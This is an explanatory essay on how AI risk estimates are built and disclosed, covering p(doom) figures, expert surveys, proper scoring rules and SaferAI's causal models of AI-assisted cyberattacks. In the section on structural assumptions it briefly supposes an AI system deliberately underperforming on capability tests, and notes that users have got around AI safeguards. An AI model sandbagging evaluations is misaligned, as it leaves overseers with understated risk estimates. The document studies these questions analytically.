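# Publishing the Assumptions, Models and Sensitivity Analyses Behind AI Risk Estimates

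## What is an AI risk estimate, and what lies behind the number?

An AI risk estimate is a statement of how likely an AI system is to cause serious harm and how large that harm would be. Some estimates concern one product, such as the chance that criminals will use a new AI model to break into a power company. Others concern AI as a whole, including the chance that it leads to human extinction, which people in the field call "p(doom)". AI developers, academics, forecasting groups and individual researchers all publish such estimates. The supporting material they publish ranges from nothing to a full calculation that others can repeat. Checking the figure against events could mean waiting for a catastrophe, so readers often have only the reasoning behind it to judge it by.

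### The headline figures

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys forecasters, opens *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) by contrasting two sets of estimates. It reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, while experts put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Amodei's figure is about twelve times the experts' figure for 2050, but his is for extinction and theirs is for catastrophe, and the periods may also differ.

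The 25% comes from an onstage interview in September 2025. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), when asked for his p(doom), Amodei, who dislikes the term, answered that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well". His answer, as Axios printed it, doesn't specify a specific outcome or a time period. Axios itself explained p(doom) as the chance that AI "destroys humanity", and the "next few decades" appear only in the institute's retelling.

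Amodei's earlier statements don't define the outcome any more precisely. Fortune (2023) quoted his estimate as "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". A few months later he gave a range of 10% to 25% for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023). The summary accompanying the transcript of a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), gives 10–25% for "civilizational collapse". Civilization could collapse and leave billions of people alive, and things could go really, really badly under a permanent dictatorship that killed relatively few people.

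The experts' figures have a much tighter definition. They come from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death, within a five-year period, of more than 10% of the people alive when the period began, which is over 800 million deaths at today's population. The 0.3% and the 2% are the median expert's answers.

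Whether Amodei and the panel disagree therefore depends on what Amodei meant. Someone could consistently believe that AI has a 25% chance of leaving the world in a terrible state and a 2% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. If Amodei meant extinction by mid-century, the disagreement is larger than twelvefold, because extinction is only one way to pass the panel's threshold and so must be less likely than passing it at all.

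The severity threshold matters as much within a single survey. The institute asked the same panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. Historical rates also depend on the threshold. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, a blog post on past wars, plagues and other disasters, counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of 2% a year. For events that killed at least 10%, the rate is 0.2% a year.

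The word "catastrophe" can easily mislead readers who don't know how a survey defines it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 and counted as catastrophic either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, even with no deaths. In a business-as-usual scenario, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. The definition helps explain why this looks irreconcilable with 0.3% by the same year. Axios' article on the survey, *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), left out the financial threshold. It reported that the experts saw a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do mass harm "that could kill millions".

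Differences in definition probably do not explain the whole gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave at most a one-in-four chance, by 2031, of any event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. That is hard to reconcile with 18 separate risks at more than 10% each, even allowing for the wider range of harms that the MIT and Queensland researchers counted. The two groups of experts may actually disagree about the risks, but a reader needs to match the outcomes and dates before starting to ask whether they do.

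### What an estimate has to contain

A usable risk estimate gives a likelihood and a severity, over a stated period, for a stated system. The system is the part most often missing from headline figures. All the numbers above concern AI in general, worldwide, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs an estimate for that model, with its particular safeguards and users. The developer can't use a 2% chance of catastrophe from all AI by 2050 to judge whether one release is safe. A description of the system should also include the conditions it operates in, which is why the MIT and Queensland researchers asked their experts about two futures, one with business as usual and one with practical countermeasures.

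In reports arguing how much risk their models pose, AI developers often use graded terms such as "very low" instead of numbers. These terms avoid the false precision of "1.3%", which is a legitimate reason to prefer them when a risk is poorly understood. But one reader may take "very low" to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million, and neither can use it in a calculation or compare it with a numerical limit.

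Authors can narrow the gap by tying each word to a threshold. MIT's FutureTech research group did this in the severity scale it published for the 272-expert survey. The top grade, "catastrophic", covers more than a million deaths, economic damage from $100 billion to over $10 trillion, and several harms without a death toll, including a total surveillance state. Even with this definition, two experts who both choose "catastrophic" can have in mind economic losses that differ a hundredfold.

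### Chance and ignorance

A percentage can also reflect different kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about chance events remains even when someone understands the process perfectly, as with the throw of a fair die. Other uncertainty exists because nobody has found something out yet, and research can reduce it.

Suppose ten companies each release a powerful AI system, and two analysts both publish a 10% chance of disaster per release. The first analyst treats the releases as independent, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The second is 90% sure that the safety method all ten companies use is sound, and expects every release to end in disaster if it is not. For that analyst, the chance of at least one disaster stays at 10% no matter how many companies release systems, and a good experiment before the first release could show whether the method is sound.

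This difference comes up constantly in public debate. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observed that inside an AI laboratory a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas people outside hear something like the failure rate of an aircraft. Hubinger's statement specifies an outcome and a period, but not how much of the 10% would go away if researchers learned more.

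A group's median also hides disagreement among its members. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel that later produced the 0.3% and 2% figures. Across all the panel's questions, roughly half of the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts. AI forecasters also disagree. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading AI models a similar question about an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, their answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%.

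### Model, inputs and sensitivity analysis

A worked-out estimate is based on a causal model, which is an explicit account of the steps that lead from an AI system to a harm, with a value for each step. The model's structural assumptions are the choices of which steps to include and how they connect.

The inputs are the values that the authors give to the model's parameters, which are quantities such as the number of attackers. They take these values from records and tests, or from expert elicitation, a structured way to get numerical judgements from experts.

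A sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when its assumptions change. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey includes a rudimentary one. If AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, the median expert estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by that year is 0.08%. If AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, the estimate is 1%, about twelve times as high. For a catastrophe by 2050, the two estimates are 1% and 5%. A reader who expects rapid progress therefore has reason to use the 1% estimate for 2030 instead of the headline 0.3%.

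### Five levels of disclosure

Readers can question more of an estimate when its authors publish more of this material. The table uses an invented example in which a company is about to release an AI model that can write attack software. The company estimates a 3% chance that, within a year of release, a criminal group will use the model to shut down a water utility for more than a week. Each level in the table includes everything in the levels above it.

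| Level | What the authors publish | The invented estimate at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The number alone | 3% within a year |
| 2 | The number and a narrative | Few criminal groups will try, the safeguards stop most of them, and break-ins seldom cause long outages |
| 3 | The structure of the model | Groups that try × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance of breaking into a utility × chance that a break-in causes a week's outage |
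| 4 | The inputs with their sources | 20 groups (last year's police count); 10% (the company's own tests); 15% (median of three experts, who answered 2%, 15% and 40%); 10% (2 of 20 past break-ins) |
| 5 | A model that others can run | A spreadsheet or program in which a reader can change any value or step |

At level 1, a reader can ask what the number refers to and compare it with other people's numbers. A reader who thinks 3% is far too low can say so, but has nothing more specific to dispute. Amodei's 25%, as Axios reported it, is at this level.

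A narrative adds claims that a reader can dispute, for example by asking whether the company considered groups backed by a government. But the reader still can't tell how much each claim affects the estimate. "Most" might mean that the safeguards stop 60% of groups or 99%, and the estimate would be forty times higher at 60% than at 99%. The Forecasting Research Institute's account of its survey is roughly at level 2. It gives medians and a summary of the experts' written reasons, one of which is that smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity. A reader can dispute that reason but can't tell by how many percentage points it changed the experts' estimates.

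The formula in the invented estimate assumes that each group must find its own way past the safeguards. In reality, the first group to succeed might post its method online for the other nineteen. The formula also assumes that each group makes one attempt a year. Readers can see these structural assumptions in the formula, but would hardly notice them if they read only the narrative.

The inputs are also open to objection. Last year's police count predates the AI model, which may draw in groups that previously lacked the skill. The company tested its own safeguards. The record contains only two outages in 20 break-ins, and a third outage would raise the estimate from 3% to 4.5%. The three experts disagree widely. Using their lowest answer would reduce the estimate to about 0.4%, and using their highest would raise it to about 8%.

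Level 4 also lets the reader quantify the structural objection. If each of 20 groups has a 10% chance of finding a way past the safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If all 20 can then use the method, each has a 1.5% chance of causing the outage (15% × 10%), and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.985²⁰, or 26%. Multiplying the two chances gives about 23%, nearly eight times the published figure and well above anything the experts' disagreement could produce.

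A reader can work through a four-step model with pen and paper. For a model with dozens of parameters, each with a range of possible values, a reader needs the working file to find out which assumptions most affect the result, or just to check that the inputs yield the published number. Any step that the authors didn't think of will be missing from the file too, though at level 5 a reader who thinks of it can add it.

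Real estimates do not always fit the ladder. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) published a 15% probability for a third world war, along with its four forecasters' figures (10%, 10%, 40% and 12%), the rule for combining them (the geometric mean) and their comments. Readers can check the calculation and work out that an ordinary average would have given 18%, or that leaving out the 40% would have given about 11%. This level of detail belongs to level 4, but the forecasters had no common causal model to publish. Their comments partly make up for that. One forecaster starts from odds of about 10% each for a war between the United States and China and one between Russia and NATO, then gives perhaps a 50% chance that such a war would kill ten million people or more. Another puts the chance of a war between the United States and China within ten years at over 50%. Much of the disagreement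 seems to come from their different estimates of the chance of a war between the United States and China.

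## If events cannot check the number, what can its authors be held to account for?

The case for publishing more than a number rests on an argument about accountability:

1. People can hold the authors of an estimate to account only if they have some standard to apply to it.
2. For an ordinary forecast, that standard is the outcome.
3. For a rare catastrophe, outcomes come too seldom to serve as a standard, or too late.
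4. The standard must therefore be the quality of the reasoning behind the estimate.
5. Other people can apply that standard only if they can see the reasoning.

Someone who accepts all five steps should conclude that nobody can hold a company to account for a bare claim of "0.01% a year". The third step is mostly arithmetic and holds for most, but not all, published estimates of AI catastrophe. The fourth is more open to dispute.

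### How outcomes grade an ordinary forecast

A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. But over several hundred such forecasts, it should rain about 70% of the time, and a scoring rule measures how closely the forecasts match the outcomes. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field's methods, traces scoring rules to Brier's 1950 work on weather forecasts. In its simplest form, the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't.

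Statisticians call the rule "proper" because forecasters can never expect a better score by reporting something other than what they believe. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70%, and reports 70%, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 100% worsens the expected score to 0.30, and hedging at 50% worsens it to 0.25. The logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, is also proper. Logarithmic scores closer to zero are better.

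Scores like these have separated good forecasters from bad ones. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) describe a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. Over more than 400 questions, their program's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of the control group, rival research teams and a market in which intelligence analysts with classified information traded predictions. But the organizers had picked questions that would resolve soon and that they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of a yes.

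Estimates of catastrophe usually fall outside that range. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. If no catastrophe happens that year, their Brier scores differ by about one millionth. If one does happen, they score 0.998 and 0.9998, which are still nearly equal even though the first forecaster thought a catastrophe ten times as likely.

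The logarithmic score separates them better in that case, at −6.9 and −9.2, and a forecaster who had said zero would score minus infinity. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it for anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. But the improvement appears only if the catastrophe happens. After a year without one, the two logarithmic scores differ by 0.0009.

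### What a quiet year is worth

If the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, the chance of ten years in a row without the event is 0.999¹⁰, or 99.00%. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, the chance is 0.9999¹⁰, or 99.90%. Ten years without the event are therefore about 1.009 times as likely under the lower figure. After those ten years, a reader who first thought the two figures equally plausible should put 50.2% on the lower one.

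A factor of 20 would take the same reader to about 95%. Reaching it would require ln 20 ÷ ln(0.9999 ÷ 0.999), or about 3,300, quiet years. The calculation also assumes the risk stays the same from year to year, but AI developers replace their systems too quickly for anyone to collect even ten years of evidence about one of them.

Even a tiny probability can be checked if enough cases can be observed. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the US aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 aircraft-years. Ten thousand aircraft flying around the clock would log that many hours in under twelve years. An estimate of global catastrophe concerns a single world, which provides only one year of observation per calendar year.

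Even thousands of trials may be too few to show which of two forecasts is better. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) calculated how often 10,000 trials would be enough to rank a forecast of 1 in 1,000 against one a third as high. It ranked one above the other only when the confidence interval for the difference in their scores excluded zero. When the true probability was 1 in 1,000, the Brier score failed to rank them 79% of the time and the logarithmic score failed 70% of the time. When the lower forecast was true, each score failed about 85% of the time.

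A single catastrophe would be much stronger evidence than a quiet year. It would favor 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 10,000 by a factor of ten, and it would take more than 2,500 quiet years to cancel that out. But the evidence would come after the harm, and after an extinction nobody would be left to use it. According to *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), judging forecasters only when disaster strikes also makes even the most skillful forecasts look like failures and encourages forecasters to overstate extreme outcomes. Serafini and colleagues chose 1 in 1,000 because it is comparable to the estimated probability of a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck there. The earthquake does not show that the estimate was wrong, since one in a thousand such forecasts should be followed by an earthquake.

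### When the estimate is high

Years without a catastrophe are stronger evidence against high estimates than against low ones. If one forecaster puts the risk at 10% a year and another at 1%, about 31 such years would favor the lower figure by a factor of 20. Events could therefore discredit a published estimate of 10% a year within the forecaster's career.

Few of the headline figures are that high, because most of them spread the risk over decades. Suppose that Amodei's 25% and the expert panel's 2% referred to the same catastrophe by 2050, which they probably don't. If 2050 arrived without one, that would favor the panel's estimate by a factor of only 0.98 ÷ 0.75, or 1.3. An uneventful period can count against an estimate by a factor of 20 only if the estimate put the chance of catastrophe at 95% or more, so a 25% estimate can be badly wrong even if no strong evidence against it ever appears.

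Lowering the threshold for what counts as a disaster helps more. The panel put the chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%. If such an event happened, the evidence would favor the panel over a rival who said 10% by a factor of about 6. If it didn't, the evidence would favor the rival by a factor of 2.4. Either result would be useful evidence about the panel's judgment, but it wouldn't show how often events of that size grow into ones that kill a tenth of humanity.

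### Checking the steps before the catastrophe

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts, who did not resolve what the paper calls a fundamental epistemological challenge. The standard test of a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, as insurers can do with flood models and flood records. There are no such records for AI catastrophes, and nobody has documented the near misses well. Modelers therefore can't show that a model is valid without the outcomes it is meant to help people avoid.

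One of its suggestions was partial validation, which means testing single components of a risk model when nobody can test the whole. Jackson and colleagues envisage doing this with randomized trials. Developers and evaluators already run "uplift" studies, which measure how much an AI system adds to what a harmful actor can do, for instance by giving novice hackers unrestricted access to the system and setting them a challenge. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the results with the risk model's estimates before feeding them into the risk model, because modelers who adjust a parameter to fit a trial can't then count the fit as a success.

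The invented estimate from the previous section shows how much checking one step can add. The company assumed 20 criminal groups when it estimated a 3% risk. Suppose a critic says the new AI model will attract 60 groups, raising the risk to 9%. A year without an outage would favor the company's estimate by a factor of only 0.97 ÷ 0.91, or 1.07. A new police count at the end of the year could show whether the company or the critic was closer on the number of groups.

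Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the risk-management organization SaferAI, want to register predictions of the results of uplift studies in advance. They also expect some of their predictions to show up in data on real attacks. One of their models predicts substantially more double-extortion ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI systems reach top scores on BountyBench, a test of hacking skill. In these attacks, criminals lock victims out of their files and also threaten to publish stolen copies. Murray and colleagues think the rise should be large enough for firms that track cyberattacks to notice. If a model predicted ten times the damage and the yearly figures showed no change, they would treat that as significant evidence against the model.

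A rise in attacks would be harder to interpret. AI systems improve while attackers and defenders change their methods, so Murray and colleagues warn that analysts will struggle to attribute a trend to any one level of AI capability. Incident reports are also poor. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop noted that sources differ widely on the damage from the same kinds of incident, and that records seldom show whether the attackers used AI. As more attackers adopt AI, data on attacks without it will become scarcer, and researchers will lose the baseline they need to measure uplift.

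Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk of such attacks. This limit is loose, because thirty years without an attack would rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only yearly rates above about 9.5%, and only if the conditions of those years still held.

Outcomes can therefore test parts of an estimate, so the third step of the argument is too strong. The last part of the chain, where an ordinary incident becomes a catastrophe, usually remains untested. If a model multiplies four factors, and three are exactly right but the one for this last part is ten times too low, the final estimate is also ten times too low.

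Partial validation also depends on disclosure, which is a reason to publish the value assumed for each step. A trial in which a third of the testers got past the safeguards would contradict a published value of 10% for that step. If a company had stated only that the risk is 3%, the trial would not contradict it, because the company could say that it had assumed a third all along and had expected fewer groups to try.

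### What a forecaster's record can show

Readers might instead trust people who have been right about other things. Tetlock and colleagues imagine a US president being warned in the fall of 2019 that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. They ask whether the president would have been more likely to act if the briefers had a measured record of accuracy. Presumably the answer is yes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, so that readers can learn which kinds of forecaster to trust. It also describes extending these methods to long-range questions as an open problem.

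The best evidence on whether a good forecasting record carries over to forecasts of long-run risk comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts on particular threats and others "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 of 172 questions that have since resolved. The correlations between accuracy on those questions and views on long-run risk were all close to zero. Participants who had been accurate in the short run held views from across the debate about extinction, so their records would not have helped a reader decide which side to believe.

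The test was weak because it had only 38 questions and the answers covered only a few years. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen, on which always predicting "no" scores well.

A forecaster's record on narrower questions may be more useful. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the experts had given 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. These results are little direct evidence about extinction, but most estimates of AI risk depend partly on the speed of AI progress. A reader who knows that a forecaster expects slow progress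 and has underestimated it before has a specific reason to adjust the estimate upward. To make that adjustment, the reader needs to know what rate of progress the forecaster assumed.

Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect methods for improving forecasts to become less effective as events become rarer, although nobody knows at what point they stop helping. Tetlock had gone further in a 2013 paper with Nassim Taleb, a critic of forecasting tournaments for extreme risks. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes the two as writing that nobody had worked out how to design a tournament to test probabilities below 1%.

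### Sound reasoning and false numbers

The fourth step is that the standard must be the quality of the reasoning. Agreement between independent estimates is another possible standard, and it is worth having, but it doesn't replace the reasoning. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose supplementing accuracy scores with "intersubjective" ones, which rely on other people's judgments where events can't settle the question. Murray and colleagues compare the results of separate experiments for a similar purpose, but they acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong. If two teams took their number of attackers from the same faulty police report, they would agree closely, and only someone who could see their inputs would know why.

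A harder objection is that good reasoning can lead to a false number. Analysts can use the best available data, calculate correctly and describe their uncertainty, and still leave out the route by which the disaster happens. Careless analysts can also reach the right number by luck. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues for numerical estimates but accepts that the methods behind them are only as valid as their assumptions. It also warns that people tend to give too much weight to figures that look precise.

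Authors can be judged by their reasoning, much as courts judge doctors by their treatment. A doctor who treats a patient competently is not negligent if the patient dies. Similarly, a risk estimate can pass every check on its reasoning without being shown to be accurate, and a regulator who takes passing those checks as proof of accuracy will be too confident in the estimate.

Reasoning is also a less decisive standard than an outcome, because competent judges disagree about it. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament spent four months explaining their judgments to each other, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither side materially changed the other's views, and the specialists remained more worried, especially about AI.

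Readers can still establish some faults without knowing the true probability of a catastrophe. They can find that the published inputs don't produce the published result, that a source doesn't support the value taken from it, or that the authors left out a study they knew about. An auditor who sees the reasoning in confidence could find the same faults, so the fifth step supports disclosure to someone competent and independent, but full publication needs further justification.

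Authors can also be held to account for what they do after they publish. Jackson and colleagues suggest recording the assumption behind each parameter, the evidence for it and how confident the authors are in it. The authors would then review the affected assumptions when a much more capable AI model is released or a new kind of attack is reported. The workshop participants generally preferred reviews triggered by such events to reviews on a fixed schedule alone. Under this system, a company that had assumed 20 criminal groups and then learned of 60 would have to revise its 3% estimate or explain why it had not, whether or not any utility had lost its water supply.

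## What does a published causal model show?

Some of the first detailed causal models of AI risk come from SaferAI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack and estimates how much more damage each would do in a year if the attackers used AI.

### From scenarios to a simulation

The team began by choosing scenarios, each defined by an attacker, a target and a method. The attackers ranged from amateurs to the most capable state agencies. The example categories in the accompanying methodology by Murray and colleagues allow 560 combinations, so the team kept only those that were realistic, had been common in the past and seemed likely to change with AI. Nine remained: phishing by amateurs, data theft, the theft and sale of login details, attacks that overload a website, ransomware against small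 firms and against large ones, sabotage of small and of large infrastructure sites, and espionage by a state.

Next they broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it. They included a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail.

They then estimated a baseline for a world where AI gives attackers no useful help. They took its values from crime statistics, case studies and security firms' reports, mostly covering the previous two or three years. These sources are incomplete because attackers seldom report failed attacks and victims often don't disclose successful ones.

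In the fourth step, the team chose two public tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench, to measure AI ability. Each test has 40 tasks, and the team linked each parameter to one of the two. Neither test covers deceiving people, so the phishing estimates depend partly on a test of hacking skill.

After choosing the tests, the team collected estimates of each parameter for attackers who have an AI system that can solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the team used an AI model to simulate five experts.

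The last step was a Monte Carlo simulation. In each round, the computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for every parameter from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. The spread of totals over many rounds shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly harm. It doesn't show how much worse a bad year would be than a good one, so a reader who takes the top of the range as the worst case will underestimate it.

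### The formula and a worked case

All nine models use the same formula:

Yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is itself a product, with one factor for each step of the attack:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

A value of 0.5 for step 2 means that half of the attempts that get through step 1 also get through step 2. Multiplying such values is valid even if the steps are related, as long as the experts estimated each value only for attempts that get through the earlier steps.

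Suppose that, without AI, 100 actors each attempt a three-step attack twice a year. The steps succeed with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25, so one attempt in ten succeeds. If each success causes $1 million of harm, the 20 successes cause $20 million of harm a year. With AI, there are 130 actors and the probabilities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.35. About 17% of the 260 attempts now succeed, and the yearly harm is about $43.7 million.

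A critic could dispute any entry. The last column of the table gives the total with AI if the critic is right about that entry and the others stay the same.

| Entry | Without AI | With AI | A possible objection | Total with AI if the objection is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 130 | AI will attract 100 newcomers, not 30 | $67.2 million |
| Attempts per actor | 2 | 2 | AI saves time, so each actor will make 3 | $65.5 million |
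| Step 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | AI will make this step certain to succeed | $54.6 million |
| Step 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | No test shows that AI helps here | $36.4 million |
| Step 3 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Defenders will use AI too and hold the line | $31.2 million |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million | One success in 100 will cost $200 million | $130.6 million |

The entries also show where the increase comes from. Harm grows by a factor of 2.18, which is 1.3 (more actors) × 1.2 (step 2) × 1.4 (step 3). On a logarithmic scale, step 3 accounts for 43% of the growth, the extra actors for 34% and step 2 for 23%. Murray and colleagues break down the increases in their own models the same way.

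The modelers could have asked experts for the total risk directly, which would have taken less work. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the argument that with only a total, they couldn't have attributed the risk to its parts.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the detail has a drawback. An expert estimating how often state agencies break into networks can draw on experience of how such attempts end, whatever route they take. If the same expert has to estimate the parts of each route, some routes will be missing. Two experts may also picture different routes, so their combined answers may describe an attack nobody would carry out. A model can therefore be easier to criticize than a single informed judgment but less accurate.

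### Which way the structural assumptions push the result

The team's structural assumptions are in print, so a reader can work out how each is likely to affect the estimates.

One assumption is that every step is necessary, so an attacker who fails at any of them fails altogether. Real attackers often find a way around an obstacle. Modelers normally allow for this with a "leak" term, a small probability that the attack succeeds by a route outside the model, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. If each attempt in the invented case also had a 5% chance of succeeding by some other route, with or without AI, the yearly harm would be $29 million without AI and $54.5 million with it. Leaving out the leak therefore makes both totals too low. It also overstates AI's relative effect, because AI multiplies the harm by 2.2 when the leak is left out but by only 1.9 when it is included.

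The model treats each step as either a success or a failure, so an attacker caught halfway causes no damage, even though the victim would still have to pay for the clean-up. If each of the 216 failed attempts with AI cost its target $50,000, the total would rise by about $11 million. The model can also overestimate the damage, because a clumsy break-in counts as a success even though it may have alerted the defenders and made the later steps harder.

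Two omissions push the estimates up. The team didn't model how defenders would respond to attackers' use of AI, because attackers are likely to adopt it faster. They also left out the effect of safeguards and assumed that attackers can use everything the AI system can do, because determined users have so far got around its safeguards. In the invented case, if safeguards stopped half of the existing attackers from using the AI system and kept away half of the newcomers, the total would be $31.8 million, halving the increase.

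Other simplifications probably make the estimates too low. In the models, the number of attackers doesn't depend on the chance of success, although easier attacks should tempt more people. The experts also gave ranges for average damage. That average is hard to judge when rare disasters make up much of it, as in the last row of the table. Murray and colleagues recommend modeling extreme losses separately.

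The models also treat AI systems' test scores as accurate measures of ability. If testers fail to draw out a system's full ability, or the system deliberately underperforms, the estimates for all nine scenarios will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of such understated scores to matter more than any other parameter once it is added to the models.

### What the nine models found

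With the AI systems of October 2025, the estimated harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for phishing by amateurs. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, but Murray and colleagues also made estimates for a system that could reliably solve every task in both tests. Those estimates were generally higher still.

No single factor drove the increases. A factor that was crucial in one scenario was often insignificant in another, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The results were also inconsistent on whether AI helps unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. The paired scenarios were designed to test whether AI lets attackers move up to larger targets. There was no clear sign of this for ransomware, and the evidence for infrastructure was mixed.

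Estimated harm fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts said this was because the AI tools of the time would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But part of the fall came from how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as the size of a ransom, the team calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose the most likely baseline ransom is $1 million, within a range of almost nothing to $20 million. The average is then about $4 million. If a simulated expert says that with AI the most likely ransom is $1.5 million, within a range of $0.5 million to $3 million, the average drops to about $1.6 million even though the most likely ransom has gone up.

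In discussing the two decreases, Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts had often narrowed the ranges in this way. Without that explanation, a reader might have seen the espionage result as evidence that AI hinders spies.

The simulated experts may also have been too cautious in general. In the one scenario where both groups gave estimates, the human experts expected a much larger increase in harm, possibly by more than a factor of ten.

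The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions but thinks the results can still support comparisons, such as which defenses to strengthen first. That seems reasonable for large differences. But the narrowed ranges affected the direction of some results as well as their size, so readers should check the inputs before relying on a comparison. They can do this most fully for ransomware against small firms, because the team published a worked example of that model with its values. That disclosure reaches level 4 on the ladder in the first section. The team promised to release its code and an interactive tool separately.

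### Two other designs

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives up precision to cover more kinds of harm. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and to estimate how likely they are. In the version for AI, assessors start with a long list of the system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, access to tools and data, and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine each item in turn at the highest level plausible for that system, keep everything else the same, and ask what new harms become possible.

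The assessors look for harms from a system's dangerous capabilities and from its poor performance on useful tasks. They can therefore include accidents, which SaferAI's formula excludes because it starts with a number of attackers.

They then rate each harm's likelihood and severity in broad bands and record the evidence, assumptions and uncertainties at every step. Murray and colleagues describe the likelihood as the product of three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that harm follows the misuse.

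Bands make some disputes unimportant. If a band for yearly harm ran from $10 million to $100 million, five of the six objections in the table would leave the invented case in that band, and only the rare $200 million loss would move it out. But the rise from $20 million to $43.7 million would also stay within the band, so an assessor could miss that AI had more than doubled the harm. Wisakanto and colleagues defend this trade-off by arguing that a mediocre answer to the right question is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

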